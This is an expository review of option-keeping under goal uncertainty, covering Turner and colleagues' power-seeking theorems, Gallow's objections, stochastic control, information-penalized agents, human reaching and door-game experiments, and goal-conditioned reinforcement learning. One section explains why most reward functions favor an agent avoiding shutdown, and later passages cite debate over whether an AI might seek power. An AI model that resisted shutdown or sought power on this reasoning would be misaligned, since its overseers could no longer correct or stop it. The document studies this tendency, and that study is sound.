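An agent that is waiting to learn its rewards stops before the branch. If γ is 0.9 and the agent learns them after one step, waiting on the landing is worth 0.675 and waiting in front of the doors is worth 0.669. The landing is closer to three of the end states, while the spot in front of the doors leaves all four open. A more patient agent, with γ above about 0.91, should wait in front of the doors.

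Turner and colleagues proved a general version of the observer's bet by considering every way of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states. Four different rewards on A, B, C and D can be arranged in 24 ways. A has the largest reward in six of them, so the other 18 favor the second door. The proof pairs each arrangement in which A is best with the one produced by swapping the rewards of A and B. B is best in that second arrangement, so at least as many arrangements favor the second door as the first.

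Their main theorem concerns an agent that maximizes average reward per step over an endless future, without discounting. All that matters to such an agent is where it settles, which may be a single state or a cycle of states. The theorem has two conditions:

1. One set of these long-run outcomes contains a copy of another. This means that swapping some states in pairs turns the smaller set into part of the larger one.
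2. No other outcome that could be uniquely best shares a state with either set.

Then, for every reward function, at least as many arrangements of its rewards make it best to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one.

Discounting weakens the effect. Since B, C and D are one step farther away than A, the second door is best for a share of 0.75γ of reward functions, which is 67.5 percent when γ is 0.9 and less than half when γ is below two thirds. Turner and colleagues also have a result that holds for every discount factor, but under a stricter condition. Everything the agent could do after one action, step by step, must have a copy among the things it could do after the other.

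They write that their results "do not hinge on such uncertainty" about the reward function, because the results also cover a single known reward function. In that case the theorem is about the rearrangements of that function and does not predict what the agent with that function will do. If the reward is all at A, the agent takes the first door, even though three of the four ways of placing that reward would send it through the second. The agent knows its goal in every case, so only the observer's uncertainty matters here.

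In a small example from the same paper, one move leads to a place from which the agent can reach any of three end states, and another leads to a place from which it can reach only two of them. For a patient agent with random rewards, the first place has a POWER (normalized value averaged over goals) of 3/4, and the second has 2/3. An agent that will learn its rewards after the move should always choose the first place. But among agents that already know their rewards, only a third should choose it, because the first place is a detour for the other two thirds.

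The theorem bears on AI safety because being switched off is usually a single end state that the agent cannot leave. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a Pac-Man position in which moving left gets the player killed, while moving in other directions keeps thousands of long-run outcomes available. Most reward functions, including ones very different from the game's score, therefore favor staying alive.

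The paper has important limits because it assumes that the agent acts optimally in a finite world it observes completely. It also counts every arrangement of rewards equally, although designers choose reward functions on purpose. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, relaxes the optimality assumption by extending the result to many decision procedures that can be redirected to different outcomes by changing their parameters. It also shows that the tendency grows with the amount of power at stake.

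### Gallow's objections

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would want the same means, such as survival and resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow tests this idea by asking what a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do.

He proves that, in any single choice between two acts, an agent with random desires is equally likely to favor either one. This is consistent with the three-to-one bet, because the second door has the advantage only if the agent can choose again on the landing. If a lottery picked B, C or D instead, each door would be best half the time.

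Gallow accepts that later choices create such a bias. In his example, an agent is offered a different prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes and independent desires, the first prize is the favorite one time in ten, so nine agents in ten wait, each knowing exactly which prize it is waiting for.

He objects that this bias favors acts that allow more choices, even if they make further choices less certain, so it is not a bias toward survival or power. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so random desires make the agent more likely to play.

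He also argues that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get it. And when there are many acts to choose from, even the most likely one may have a small probability.

Another objection, from Gallow, is that formal work, including that of Turner and colleagues, uses "small worlds", in which different acts can lead to the same outcome. He prefers "grand worlds", in which the outcome includes what the agent did, so the agent can care about the route as well as the end state. Using grand worlds can reverse a prediction. The example with three and two end states has five complete routes. If the agent has an independent random desire for each route, the move toward more POWER is best three times in five, instead of one time in three.

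Neither count is right for every agent. If an agent's desires for each route are independent, how much it wants to reach a place by one road is unrelated to how much it wants to reach it by another. This is hardly true of a courier, who mainly wants to arrive. But an agent that cares only about where it settles, and uses speed to break ties, is also a special case. The strength of the bias therefore depends on which desires agents are likely to have, and neither proof establishes that.

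Gallow's critics and allies have mostly left that point unsettled. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that the strength of convergence arguments is still under investigation, and add that an AI might want some power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that such arguments first need an account of what it means to promote a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes another bias that Gallow accepts, toward keeping one's present desires. None of these objections justifies inferring from an agent's option-seeking behavior that it is uncertain about its goal.

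### Two targets and random pushes

In the doors example, the agent never pauses. Random disturbance can make an agent that knows its goal hold back as well. Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, considers a particle that moves at constant speed toward a wall with two narrow slits, one at +1 and one at −1. It can steer sideways, at a cost that grows with the square of the steering, while random pushes knock it off course. It must pass through a slit, and either will do. If *x* is its sideways position, *T* the time left before it reaches the wall, and ν the variance that the pushes add per unit of time, the best steering is

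$$u=\frac{1}{T}\left(\tanh\frac{x}{\nu T}-x\right)$$

With only one slit, at *g*, the best steering would be (*g* − *x*)/*T*, whatever the noise. With two slits, the hyperbolic tangent replaces *g*. It lies between −1 and +1 and equals the average position of the slits, weighted by the chance that the pushes alone would carry the particle to each. Under these costs, a robot that averages over a user's possible goals would steer by the same formula, with its belief about the goal in place of those chances, so an observer couldn't tell the two apart by their movement alone.

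Near the center line, tanh(*x*/ν*T*) is roughly *x*/ν*T*. This is smaller than *x* while *T* is greater than 1/ν, so the particle steers back toward the middle until the critical time, 1/ν before the deadline. After that, *x*/ν*T* is larger than *x*, and the particle steers outward.

Kappen's numerical example has ν = 1 and a deadline at time 2, so the critical moment comes halfway through. The table shows the steering applied to a particle that has drifted to *x* = 0.5. Positive values mean steering toward the slit at +1.

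| Time left | Steering without random pushes | Steering with ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Without noise, the particle heads for the nearer slit from the start. With noise, a particle halfway to a slit steers back toward the middle until 0.91 time units remain, then steers outward. Doubling the noise would move the critical moment to half a time unit before the deadline, and halving the noise would move it to the start.

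Steering early is wasteful because a later push may undo it, or may carry the particle to one of the slits without steering. The controller already knows its goal and, like the owner of the widget factory, waits to learn more about the world.

The single switch from waiting to committing is specific to this example. In the longer *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005), Kappen warns that in other problems the best control could switch between waiting and committing several times as the deadline approaches. His method also requires the noise and the steering to act in the same directions, and it must penalize steering less where the noise is strong.

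That paper describes another effect of noise, which has little to do with keeping options open. A drunken spider, which sways at random, can get home over a narrow bridge or by a longer route around a lake. In the numerical version, the bridge leaves a margin of 0.1 on either side and takes four time units to cross. With ν = 0.001, uncontrolled swaying over that time has a standard deviation of about 0.06, and crossing is worthwhile. With ν = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.63, and the spider should go around the lake. It takes the longer route to avoid falling into the water, although an observer might think it was avoiding a commitment.

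### When the goal is costly to use

An agent can also know its goal and use very little of that knowledge. *What do You Want to do Today?* (van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, 2010) starts from the hypothesis that organisms use information economically. It defines *relevant goal information* as the amount of information an agent must maintain about its goal, and studies how using little of it can guide behavior.

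Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, turned a similar idea into a training objective. Their agent receives its goal at the start of every episode and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,I(A;G\mid S)$$

where *r* is the reward and *I*(*A*; *G* | *S*) measures, in each state, how much the agent's action depends on its goal. The agent pays nothing for following its *default policy*, the average of what it would do over all its goals, and pays β per unit of information for departing from it.

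Suppose an agent in an open field has to go three cells east and one cell either north or south, with equal odds, and knows from the start which it is. Every shortest route takes four steps, so an ordinary agent can turn at any point. The InfoBot objective favors turning last because it discounts the penalty for using information about the goal. Choosing between north and south uses one bit at any step, but the penalty is smaller if the choice comes later. If γ is 0.9 and β is 0.1 per bit, turning at the first step is worth 0.656 − 0.1 = 0.556, and turning at the last step is worth 0.656 − 0.073 = 0.583. The agent should therefore go east three times before turning, as would an agent that expected to learn its goal on the way.

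As the price rises, the agent also begins to ignore its goal. If reaching either target ends the episode, the probability that it turns the right way at the last step is

$$\frac{1}{1+2^{-\gamma/\beta}}$$

This is 99.8 percent when β is 0.1, 80 percent when β is 0.45, and 67 percent when β is 0.9.

Whether an agent should turn late depends on what is penalized. Without discounting, early and late turns are penalized equally, because after an early turn the agent's position shows which way it is going. If the penalty were for holding the goal in memory, the agent should turn early and then forget the goal. But if something keeps pushing the agent off course, turning early means it needs its goal again after every push, which favors turning late.

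Goyal and colleagues call the places where the agent departs from its default policy *decision states*. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end of the crossbar, every cell of the stem lies on the way to both goals, so only the junction is a decision state. They trained agents on mazes with two rooms and tested them on chains of ten small rooms. The agent with the information penalty solved nearly all of the chains, while an ordinary goal-conditioned agent solved fewer than half. These success rates are good evidence that habits shared between goals carry over to larger mazes, but they don't measure where the agents turned.

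They then used the same quantity as a bonus for exploring new mazes. An agent earned extra reward for visiting decision states. This bonus was proportional to how much the goal mattered there and shrank with the square root of the number of visits. Such an agent seeks out junctions even when it knows its goal, because it was rewarded for visiting them in training.

A limit on information about the agent's *position* has a different effect. In *A space of goals*, Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021) add up, over the route to a goal, how far an agent's choices depart from its usual mix of actions. On a five-by-five grid, going from the center to a corner takes 1.42 bits, and going back takes 5.42. To reach a corner, the agent can keep making the same two moves and let the walls stop it, but to stop in the center it has to know where it is.

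When using information carries a high penalty, Archer and colleagues' agents prefer routes along edges and into corners, even if these take more steps. At the extreme, an agent behaves the same way everywhere, as if following a compass bearing. Archer and colleagues also describe routes, which they call *infodesics*, on which an agent reaches several goals in turn by behaving in one fixed way, without attending to any of them.

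An agent waiting for its goal in an open room should avoid the corners, which have low empowerment. Uncertainty about the goal would keep it near the middle, but a shortage of information about its position draws it toward the corners. This second effect holds only if bumping into a wall carries no penalty beyond the lost time. Archer and colleagues note that a further penalty would make corners harder to reach.

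### Telling the causes apart

These agents can take identical paths, so an observer has to change something and watch how each one responds to tell them apart. The table compares an agent that is waiting for its goal with Kappen's particle and with the agent that is penalized for using its goal. The agents trained on goal-directed empowerment also turned late, but because they valued options for their own sake.

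| Change | Waiting for its goal | Either target will do, random pushes | Goal known but costly to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the goal at the start | Heads straight for it | No change, since it already knows | No change, since it already knows |
| Remove the random pushes | Still waits | Heads for one target at once | Still turns late |
| Make the goal free to use | Still waits | No change | Has no reason to turn late |
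| Announce that either target will do | Goes to one of them | No change, since this was already true | Goes to one of them, without using the goal |

The time at which an agent commits can also help show why it kept its options open. An agent that is waiting to learn its goal commits when it is told, so telling it later delays the commitment. Kappen's particle commits at a time that depends on the deadline and the strength of the noise. An agent that is penalized for using its goal turns toward it where the shared route ends, however long it takes to get there.

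Another test is to suddenly move the agent from the shared route to one side, close to one of the possible goals. An agent without a goal should go back toward the middle if waiting there is worth the trip. An agent that knows its goal, and has the capacity to use that information, goes directly to the goal from its new position, even if it had shown no preference before.

With many agents, an observer can test for the effect in Turner and colleagues' theorem by watching what the agents do after their first choice. If most agents take the door with more rooms behind it but none stops on the landing, the pattern comes from the distribution of goals. The example with three and two end states gives a sharper test. Agents that will learn their rewards after the move should all go to the place with more POWER, while only a third of those that already know their rewards should.

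An agent can keep its options open for several reasons at once, particularly if it is a person, with unsteady hands, limited attention and uncertain goals. If revealing the goal early removes only part of a detour, separate trials that reduce noise or simplify the goal can show what causes the rest.

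## Experiments with people who learn the goal late

In a laboratory, researchers can choose when a person learns her goal and keep the rest of the task the same. Outside the laboratory, people also have to act before they know their goal when there is no time to wait. *Motor planning under uncertainty* (Alhussein and Smith, 2021) gives the example of a baseball batter, who has to start his swing after seeing only the first 10 to 20 percent of the ball's flight because a pitch can arrive in 0.4 seconds.

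### Setting off between the targets

In 2010, Craig Chapman and co-authors asked people to reach quickly toward a display with several possible targets, and revealed the real one only after their hands had started to move. People tended to set off toward the midpoint of the possible targets, then turn toward the real one. Gallivan and Chapman (2014) describe the method in detail in *Three-dimensional reach trajectories as a probe of real-time decision-making*.

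The midpoint is like the hub in the room-and-hub world, since both targets are still within easy reach when the person learns the goal. But people might go there without weighing their options. Many researchers think that the brain prepares a movement to each target and blends them, so the hand goes to the middle whether or not this helps. Others think that people choose a single movement because it gives them the best chance of hitting the real target. When two targets are close together, both theories predict the same path. Telling them apart requires a task in which averaging two good movements gives a bad one.

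Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015), in *Hedging Your Bets*, trained people to start a reach on the last of four tones. On 30 percent of trials, the target jumped by 45, 90 or 135 degrees shortly before the last tone. People who started soon after a jump went toward the old target, and those who had enough time went toward the new one. After a 45-degree jump, people with an intermediate amount of time set off in a direction between the two targets. After a 135-degree jump, the starting direction mostly switched abruptly from the old target to the new one as people had more time, since a path between targets that far apart brings the hand little closer to either.

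Movements to distant targets are also less alike, so they may be harder to blend. To rule this out as the reason for the abrupt switching, Haith and colleagues kept the 45-degree jump and put virtual barriers between the targets. Anyone who hit a barrier heard an unpleasant noise and got no points. People switched abruptly with the barriers too, although the target positions had not changed.

They explain the results with a model in which a person weights the cost of missing each target by her current belief that it is the real one, and expects that belief to change as she moves. Alhussein and Smith object that the new target appeared early enough for people to know where it was before they moved, and cite the direct reaches after large jumps as evidence. This evidence is weak because the model predicts that even an uncertain person will go directly to one target when the two are far apart.

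### When there is no time to turn

Wong and Haith (2017), in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, showed people two possible targets, revealed the real one after they had begun to reach, and varied how fast they had to move. People moving fast have little time to change direction, so it is less useful for them to aim between the targets at first. In a second experiment, the targets appeared only at the signal to go, and people had to start moving within 0.4 seconds.

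| Initial speed (meters per second) | Success when starting in between | Success when going directly to one target | Share starting in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 0.20–0.30 | 74.5% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| First experiment, 0.40–0.50 | 34.9% | 44.7% | 15.7% |
| Second experiment, 0.28–0.30 | 55% | 27% | 57% |
| Second experiment, 0.36–0.38 | 27% | 40% | 31% |

In both experiments, people usually started in between at speeds where this worked better and went directly to one target at speeds where it worked worse. The second experiment produced no more starts in between than the first, and possibly fewer. It should have produced more if blending were an automatic first response that people override when they have time to think.

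However, people did not always choose the more successful strategy. If the success rates in the first experiment had held for every reach, always starting in between at the slower speed would have raised overall success from 68 to 74.5 percent. At the faster speed, always going directly would have raised it only from 43 to 45 percent. Three of the 16 participants never started in between at any speed. Wong and Haith suggest that people may differ in how they value effort or risk, or that some never discovered that they could start in between. *Motor Plans under Uncertainty Reflect a Trade-Off between Maximizing Reward and Success* (2022) supports the first suggestion by linking the choice between the two kinds of reach to how much a person tends to seek risk and reward.

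People chose these reaches for themselves, so the comparison of success rates isn't controlled. The speed manipulation shows that people can abandon the middle path but, as Alhussein and Smith point out, it doesn't show how people plan that path when they do take it.

### Making the two predictions opposite

Alhussein and Smith addressed the remaining question with a robotic handle that pushed the hand sideways as it moved. It pushed one way for the left and right targets and the other way for a center target. Sixteen people learned to push back correctly for all three. The researchers then showed the left and right targets together and revealed the real one after the hand had traveled 3 of the 20 centimeters.

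If a person blends the plans for the left and right targets, she should push back as she learned to do for those targets. If she plans a single movement up the middle, she should push the opposite way, as that movement requires. The researchers scored the measured force from −1, a perfect match to blending, to +1, a perfect match to a single plan. Before the reveal, the average score was 0.77, or 1.0 after they corrected the predictions for reaches that strayed from the intended direction.

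People might still blend the paths they intend to take instead of the forces. An earlier experiment seemed to show this, because an obstacle in front of one target shifted the starting direction away from that side. The obstacle extended so far outward that people reaching for the blocked target had to go around its inner end, toward the middle. Blending would shift the hand away from the obstacle, but so would caution.

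Alhussein and Smith repeated this experiment with 8 people, then ran it with 26 others after removing the outer part of the obstacle. People reaching for the blocked target now went around the outside, so blending should have pulled the uncertain reaches toward the obstacle. Instead, they shifted 2.7 degrees away from it. The single-plan model's predictions were typically off by about 2 degrees, compared with 13 for blending. People whose reaches varied more also kept farther from the obstacle, as expected if they were allowing for their own errors.

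These experiments are stronger evidence against simple blending than for optimal planning. The single-plan model used the halfway point between aiming straight up the middle and keeping the safety margin that people had shown with one target, rather than calculating the path with the best chance of success.

Researchers still dispute whether the brain prepares one movement or several when the goal is uncertain. *Action planning and control under uncertainty emerge through a desirability-driven competition* (2021) proposes that the brain prepares several movements in parallel, which compete according to how desirable each one is. This version may be consistent with the results on speed and barriers, because a movement that is unlikely to succeed could lose the competition. Brain recordings have not settled the question. Older experiments found activity for both targets at once, but they pooled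 many trials, so the brain could have planned for one target on some trials and the other on the rest. Alhussein and Smith cite a newer experiment that recorded 100 to 160 neurons at a time and found a plan for just one target on each trial, though only in one area of the brain.

In Alhussein and Smith's pilot tests, people who were often told they were too slow stopped taking the middle path. So the researchers set each person's time limit from that person's recent reaches, to make them fast enough about 70 percent of the time. Earlier researchers had excluded between 10 and 40 percent of their participants, largely for not taking the middle path. The averages in this literature therefore describe how people hedge when they do, and overstate how common hedging is.

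### A costly mistake and a small saving

How long people wait before choosing also depends on how bad a wrong guess would be. In *Predictive use of environmental regularities requires action relevance* (2026), people steered around an obstacle whose position followed learnable probabilities. In the first experiment, many of them ignored the probabilities and chose a side only when the obstacle appeared. An early correct guess saved a little distance, but a wrong one made the route much longer. In a second experiment with a different layout, people clearly used the probabilities in advance.

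Bernanke's bad news principle says that a firm's reason to delay comes from the losses it would avoid, and it predicts the waiting in the first experiment. People knew the goal and were uncertain only about the obstacle, so the experiment is about waiting in general rather than about waiting to learn a goal. The researchers add that some people may have learned the probabilities but thought that using them wasn't worth the effort.

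### Committing early between equal goals

In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied people who had two equally good goals and would learn nothing more about either. Participants moved a hungry figure around a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants, trying to use as few steps as possible. Occasionally, random drift pushed the figure into a neighboring cell. The researchers compared the participants with a computer planner that minimized the expected number of steps.

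In the first experiment, the last drift was deliberate. When a participant first moved toward one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the figure one cell the opposite way. This left the other restaurant two steps closer, but 35 of the 50 participants still went to the original one. The planner never did so in 50 runs. Continuing to the original restaurant was clearly suboptimal, but it added only two steps to a trip of around ten.

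A second experiment tested whether people would give up an option before they had to. At a crossroad, one path led to a single restaurant and the other kept both available. The paths were equally long, and the planner was indifferent between them. Twenty people played 240 such maps, which differed in the number of steps before the crossroad. They took the single-restaurant path 65 percent of the time when the crossroad came after two steps, 86 percent after four, and 80 percent after six.

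When the crossroad came at the very start, only 43 percent took the single-restaurant path, which was not reliably different from half. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered replication online with 31 people. Participants chose the single-restaurant path 64 percent of the time when the crossroad came after four steps, a smaller effect than before but in the same direction. When it came at the very start, they chose that path 34 percent of the time, now reliably below half. These preferences disappeared when the researchers moved the restaurants slightly so that both paths kept both options available.

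People kept both restaurants available when they had to choose immediately, but gave one up when they had a few steps to think. Perhaps the goal arrived late in this task too, because people had to decide which restaurant they wanted. Until they decided, the open path let them postpone the choice, and afterward they had no use for it. This would explain why they lost interest in the open path, but not why they chose it only 14 percent of the time, since people who were indifferent between the paths would choose it half the time.

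Cheng and colleagues offer two explanations for the stronger preference. Having only one destination to think about may save mental effort, and a clear path makes a person's behavior easier for others, and for her later self, to predict. They concede that saving effort doesn't explain why people preferred the open path at the start. Neither preference cost the participants anything, so unlike the first experiment, this one shows a habit and not a mistake. (The drifts might in principle favor the open path a little, since a push toward either restaurant would then be useful, but the planner showed no such preference.)

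In a third experiment, people carried a commitment over to the next task. Two dots were always on the screen, and whenever the figure ate one, a new one appeared somewhere else. People went for the leftover dot 17 percent of the time when it was five steps farther away than the new one, but they went for the new dot only 4 percent of the time when it was five steps farther away than the leftover one. They had apparently begun to plan for the leftover dot before they knew what else would be available.

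### Paying to keep doors open

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, found the opposite tendency. Their participants had 100 clicks to spend on a computer game with three rooms. Each click inside a room earned a random payoff of a few cents, and each click on a door moved the player to another room and paid nothing. For some participants, a door shrank by a fifteenth of its width with every click spent elsewhere and vanished permanently after 15 such clicks. Clicking on the door before it vanished restored it to full size.

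| Version of the game | Door clicks, doors always available | Door clicks, doors that shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms with equal average payoffs | 7.47 | 16.70 |
| The same, after 100 practice clicks | 5.36 | 13.26 |
| Rooms with slightly unequal payoffs | 6.06 | 12.76 |
| Repeat with unequal payoffs | 4.26 | 10.13 |

In the first version, 157 people took part. The best strategy was to pick any room and stay there, because all three paid the same on average. Players gave up 14 percent of the possible earnings when their doors shrank and 8 percent when they didn't. Shin and Ariely do not call this irrational, because the players did not know that the rooms were equal and had a reason to look around.

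They then told some participants that all three averages were the same, and gave others a practice round. Both groups clicked on doors somewhat less, but shrinking doors still raised the number of door clicks about as much as before. In this 50-click version, players kept returning to the room they liked least until about click 27 if its door was shrinking, but only until about click 10 if it was not. Once a player knows that the rooms pay the same on average, a second room has no option value unless she cares about how much the payoffs vary.

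A fee for changing rooms reduced switching less than one might expect. In the version with practice clicks, players who paid 3 cents per door click made 6.65 door clicks on average, compared with 10.8 without the fee, a difference that was not quite significant (*p* = 0.066). The fee raised the cost of a switch by only about 30 percent, because Shin and Ariely's list of payoffs gives an average of 10 cents for a click in that version. They describe the fee as doubling the cost, so the result is weaker evidence that people disregard the cost than their description implies.

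Shin and Ariely's last experiment tested why people keep doors open. Some players could bring back a vanished door at any time for free, so a player who wanted only the ability to choose later had no reason to protect it. Yet these players made 10.38 door clicks on average, much closer to the 12.76 of players whose doors vanished for good than to the 6.06 of players whose doors never shrank. Charging 6 or 30 cents to reopen a door made no clear difference. They conclude that people dislike seeing an option disappear, and that this matters more here than a wish for flexibility. The evidence is modest, with 91 people in five groups, and players who forgot about the free button or didn't trust it would have acted the same way.

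### When people let the doors close

Other researchers have replicated the basic effect and found limits to it. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. When every room paid 3 points on average, players whose doors could vanish kept four to six to the end. When some rooms paid 1 point, some 3 and some 5, players found the good rooms and kept only one to three doors. The exact numbers are uncertain because each group had eight people and individuals differed widely, but people seem to keep options mainly when they can't tell which ones are worse.

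Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, recast the game as a visit to three casinos. They told 63 students that slot machines in one casino paid less the longer one played, machines in another paid more, and machines in the third paid the same. In the casino where payoffs stayed the same, the threat of losing rooms raised the number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The average payoff per play was about the same with and without the threat, so the extra switches cost roughly 4 percent of earnings.

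The threat had a much larger effect in the casino whose machines were said to wear out. A player who expects her current room to get worse has good reason to keep another one available, as does a courier who expects a new address. The rumors were false, so this caution earned the students nothing, but it was reasonable given what they had been told. Neth and colleagues argue that the apparently irrational behavior in the original game may come from a habit that works well where resources run out.

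### Longer decisions

In the reaching tasks, the real target was always revealed, and people knew all the possible targets in advance. None of these experiments revealed the target on only some trials and left people to guess on the rest. Doing so could test whether people, like the agent in the room-and-hub world, keep both options open even when they have only a small chance of learning the goal in time.

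Repetition also makes the tasks unlike most decisions that close off options. In Alhussein and Smith's first experiment, each person made 1,305 reaches and got feedback on them, so participants could learn by trial and error that the middle path worked. A wrong guess affected only one trial. Someone choosing a career or a place to live gets few attempts and slow feedback, and may be stuck with a mistake. The payments were also small. Cheng and colleagues' laboratory participants got a 5-yuan bonus for playing efficiently, which gave them little reason to avoid two extra steps.

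Shin and Ariely introduce their door game with a student who takes classes in both computer science and poetry because she doesn't know which she wants to pursue. She may learn what she likes over several years, and the classes may change what she likes. The players in the game wanted money throughout. Their extra clicks show that people will give something up to keep poor options even when they already know their goal. The game doesn't show how much a student should or would give up to keep her options open while she is still learning her goal.

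## What trained agents and language models do when the goal comes late

Participants in the reaching experiments could learn over hundreds of attempts that the middle path worked. Artificial agents also learn from repeated attempts, but in the usual training for many goals, they never receive the goal late.

### One problem for each goal

In standard goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, each training episode begins with a random draw from the goal prior. The agent sees its goal at every step, and when the episode ends the world returns to its starting state. The agent learns to maximize discounted reward averaged over goals, an objective that *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) sets out formally. Let π_g be the policy when its goal input is *g*, and J_g the expected discounted reward in episodes with that goal. The objective is then

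$$J(\pi)=\sum_{g}P(g)\,J_g(\pi_g)$$

Each term depends only on what the agent does when it has that goal, so maximizing each term separately maximizes the sum. Maximizing one term is an ordinary problem with a known goal, and on a deterministic grid the solution is the shortest path.

In the room-and-hub world, the best goal-conditioned agent enters the room when its goal is A and goes through the hub when its goal is B. Entering the room puts B out of reach, but the agent loses nothing because the goal never changes from A to B during an episode. The goal prior doesn't affect this behavior, so even if B were the goal in only one episode in a hundred, the best agent would still go to the hub in those episodes.

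An agent that has to take its first step before seeing its goal must take the same step for every goal. If Q_g(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then acting optimally for goal *g*, the two agents earn

$$\sum_g P(g)\max_a Q_g(s,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_a\sum_g P(g)\,Q_g(s,a)$$

At even odds, the value is 0.77 for the agent that sees its goal (left-hand side) and 0.729 for the agent that sees its goal one step late (right-hand side). Only the agent that sees its goal late benefits from an action that is fairly good for several goals.

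This separation into one problem per goal is exact only if the agent can store a separate policy for each goal. A neural network uses the same weights for all goals, so what it learns for one can affect its behavior for another. A small network might therefore take a middle route, but more capacity and training should remove this error.

### The link to empowerment

The same training objective is also a form of empowerment, as Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out. They start from methods that teach an agent varied skills without any reward. The skill *z* is an input to the policy, just as a goal is, and training increases the mutual information between the skill and the states the agent visits. Computing this exactly requires the probability of each skill given a state, which is hard to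 obtain. The methods therefore use a guess, *q*(*z* | *s*), and any guess gives a lower bound:

$$I(S;Z)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big]$$

The better the guess, the tighter the bound. Usually a neural network learns the guess while the agent learns its skills. Choi and colleagues instead consider a fixed guess. Each skill is a state to be reached, and the guess is that the agent is trying to reach the state it is in, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The logarithm of a normal density is a negative squared distance plus a constant, so the bound becomes

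$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{\lVert z-s\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]+\text{constant}$$

An agent that maximizes this is a goal-conditioned agent whose reward at each step is larger the closer it is to its goal. (The paper has σ² where the normal density has 2σ², which makes no difference to the best policy.)

The mutual information in this identity measures how well someone could infer the agent's goal from its states, averaged over all the goals it might have had. Training therefore teaches the agent to reach many different places from the starting state, which raises that state's effective empowerment. It does not give the agent a reason to keep the other goals reachable while it pursues one of them.

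If anything, the objective favors committing early. In the room-and-hub world, when goals A and B are equally likely, an agent that enters the room for A and the hub for B reveals its goal in the first step, which is one bit of information, while an agent that goes to the hub for both reveals nothing at that step.

In a grid world from *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), an agent that chooses its position by empowerment stays at the center if it uses closed-loop empowerment. With the open-loop version, it prefers a corridor in the corner, because a long fixed sequence of actions that starts at the center is likely to end in a reset.

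Choi and colleagues call the bound from the fixed guess "very loose", but the fixed guess ties the objective to success. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* shows that mutual information alone doesn't tie the objective to success. Suppose an agent always goes to B when its goal is A, and to A when its goal is B. Its path reveals its goal perfectly, but it never succeeds. With the fixed guess, this agent would score badly because it would be far from its goal.

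Choi and colleagues also taught a simulated humanoid 200 skills using a technique from goal-conditioned learning, in which the place where an attempt ended is treated as if it had been the goal. A classifier could identify the skill from the humanoid's states 77 percent of the time with the technique and 34 percent without it. This accuracy measures how many distinct things the agent can do when told to, which is what this kind of training improves.

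### Four ways of giving an agent its goal

A designer can change what is learned by changing when the agent gets its goal and whether the world resets. The table gives the best behavior under four procedures. The last column assumes the agent sees goal A first, except in the second row, where it sees nothing at first.

| Training procedure | Best behavior | In the room-and-hub world |
|---|---|---|
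| Goal at the start, then a reset | Take the shortest path | Enter the room |
| Goal hidden for the first step | Move to where the possible goals are cheap to reach | Go to the hub unless A is more than 90 percent likely |
| Goal may change after the first step | Treat the first goal as evidence about the final one | Go to the hub if the chance of a change is above 10 percent |
| One goal after another, no reset | Finish each goal in a state that suits the next | Enter the room, since both routes end in the same place |

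The delayed-specification theorem covers the second row. The third row is the same problem, except that the probability that the goal stays A replaces the prior probability of A. If the goal has a 30 percent chance of changing, an agent trained only with fixed goals would enter the room and earn 0.57 on average, compared with 0.729 for the hub.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains agents with the goal hidden for part of each episode and then records where they wait. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) comes closest. Its agents first learn to maximize empowerment in a gridworld without a goal, then train on particular goals. Some of them train separately on every possible goal cell, which takes 835 runs per algorithm. The experiment withholds the goal for a whole phase of training instead of part of an episode, so it tests whether empowerment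 is a good starting point for learning.

Training a standard goal-conditioned agent usually produces an estimate of each state's value for each goal. For the agent to act sensibly before it learns its goal, the designer would only have to add a rule for using the average of these estimates, much as Krakovna and colleagues did for their future-task reward.

Several recent experiments change the goal partway through an episode. In one environment from *DynaMITE-RL* (2024), two cells of a five-by-five grid are possible goals, but only one is rewarded at any time. The agent gets 1 for each step on the rewarded cell and loses 0.1 for each step elsewhere. From time to time a new session begins, and the reward moves to the other cell with probability 0.8. An agent that knew which cell was rewarded should stay on it. Stepping off would immediately lower its reward by 1.1 and would gain a similar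 amount only if the goal changed at that moment. Even a perfect agent would therefore not wait between the two cells, so changing the goal is not enough to make keeping options open worthwhile.

*DeRail* (2026) replaces a robot's instruction while the robot is carrying it out. The test uses ten tasks in the same scene, such as opening the middle drawer of a cabinet, and covers all 90 ordered pairs of an old and a new task. At the switch, the robot discards its planned movements and replans from what it sees. The score is the average success rate on the new task, which measures how well the robot recovers from a change. To test whether robots can learn to prepare for a change, researchers would have to compare how robots trained with and without switches move before the switch.

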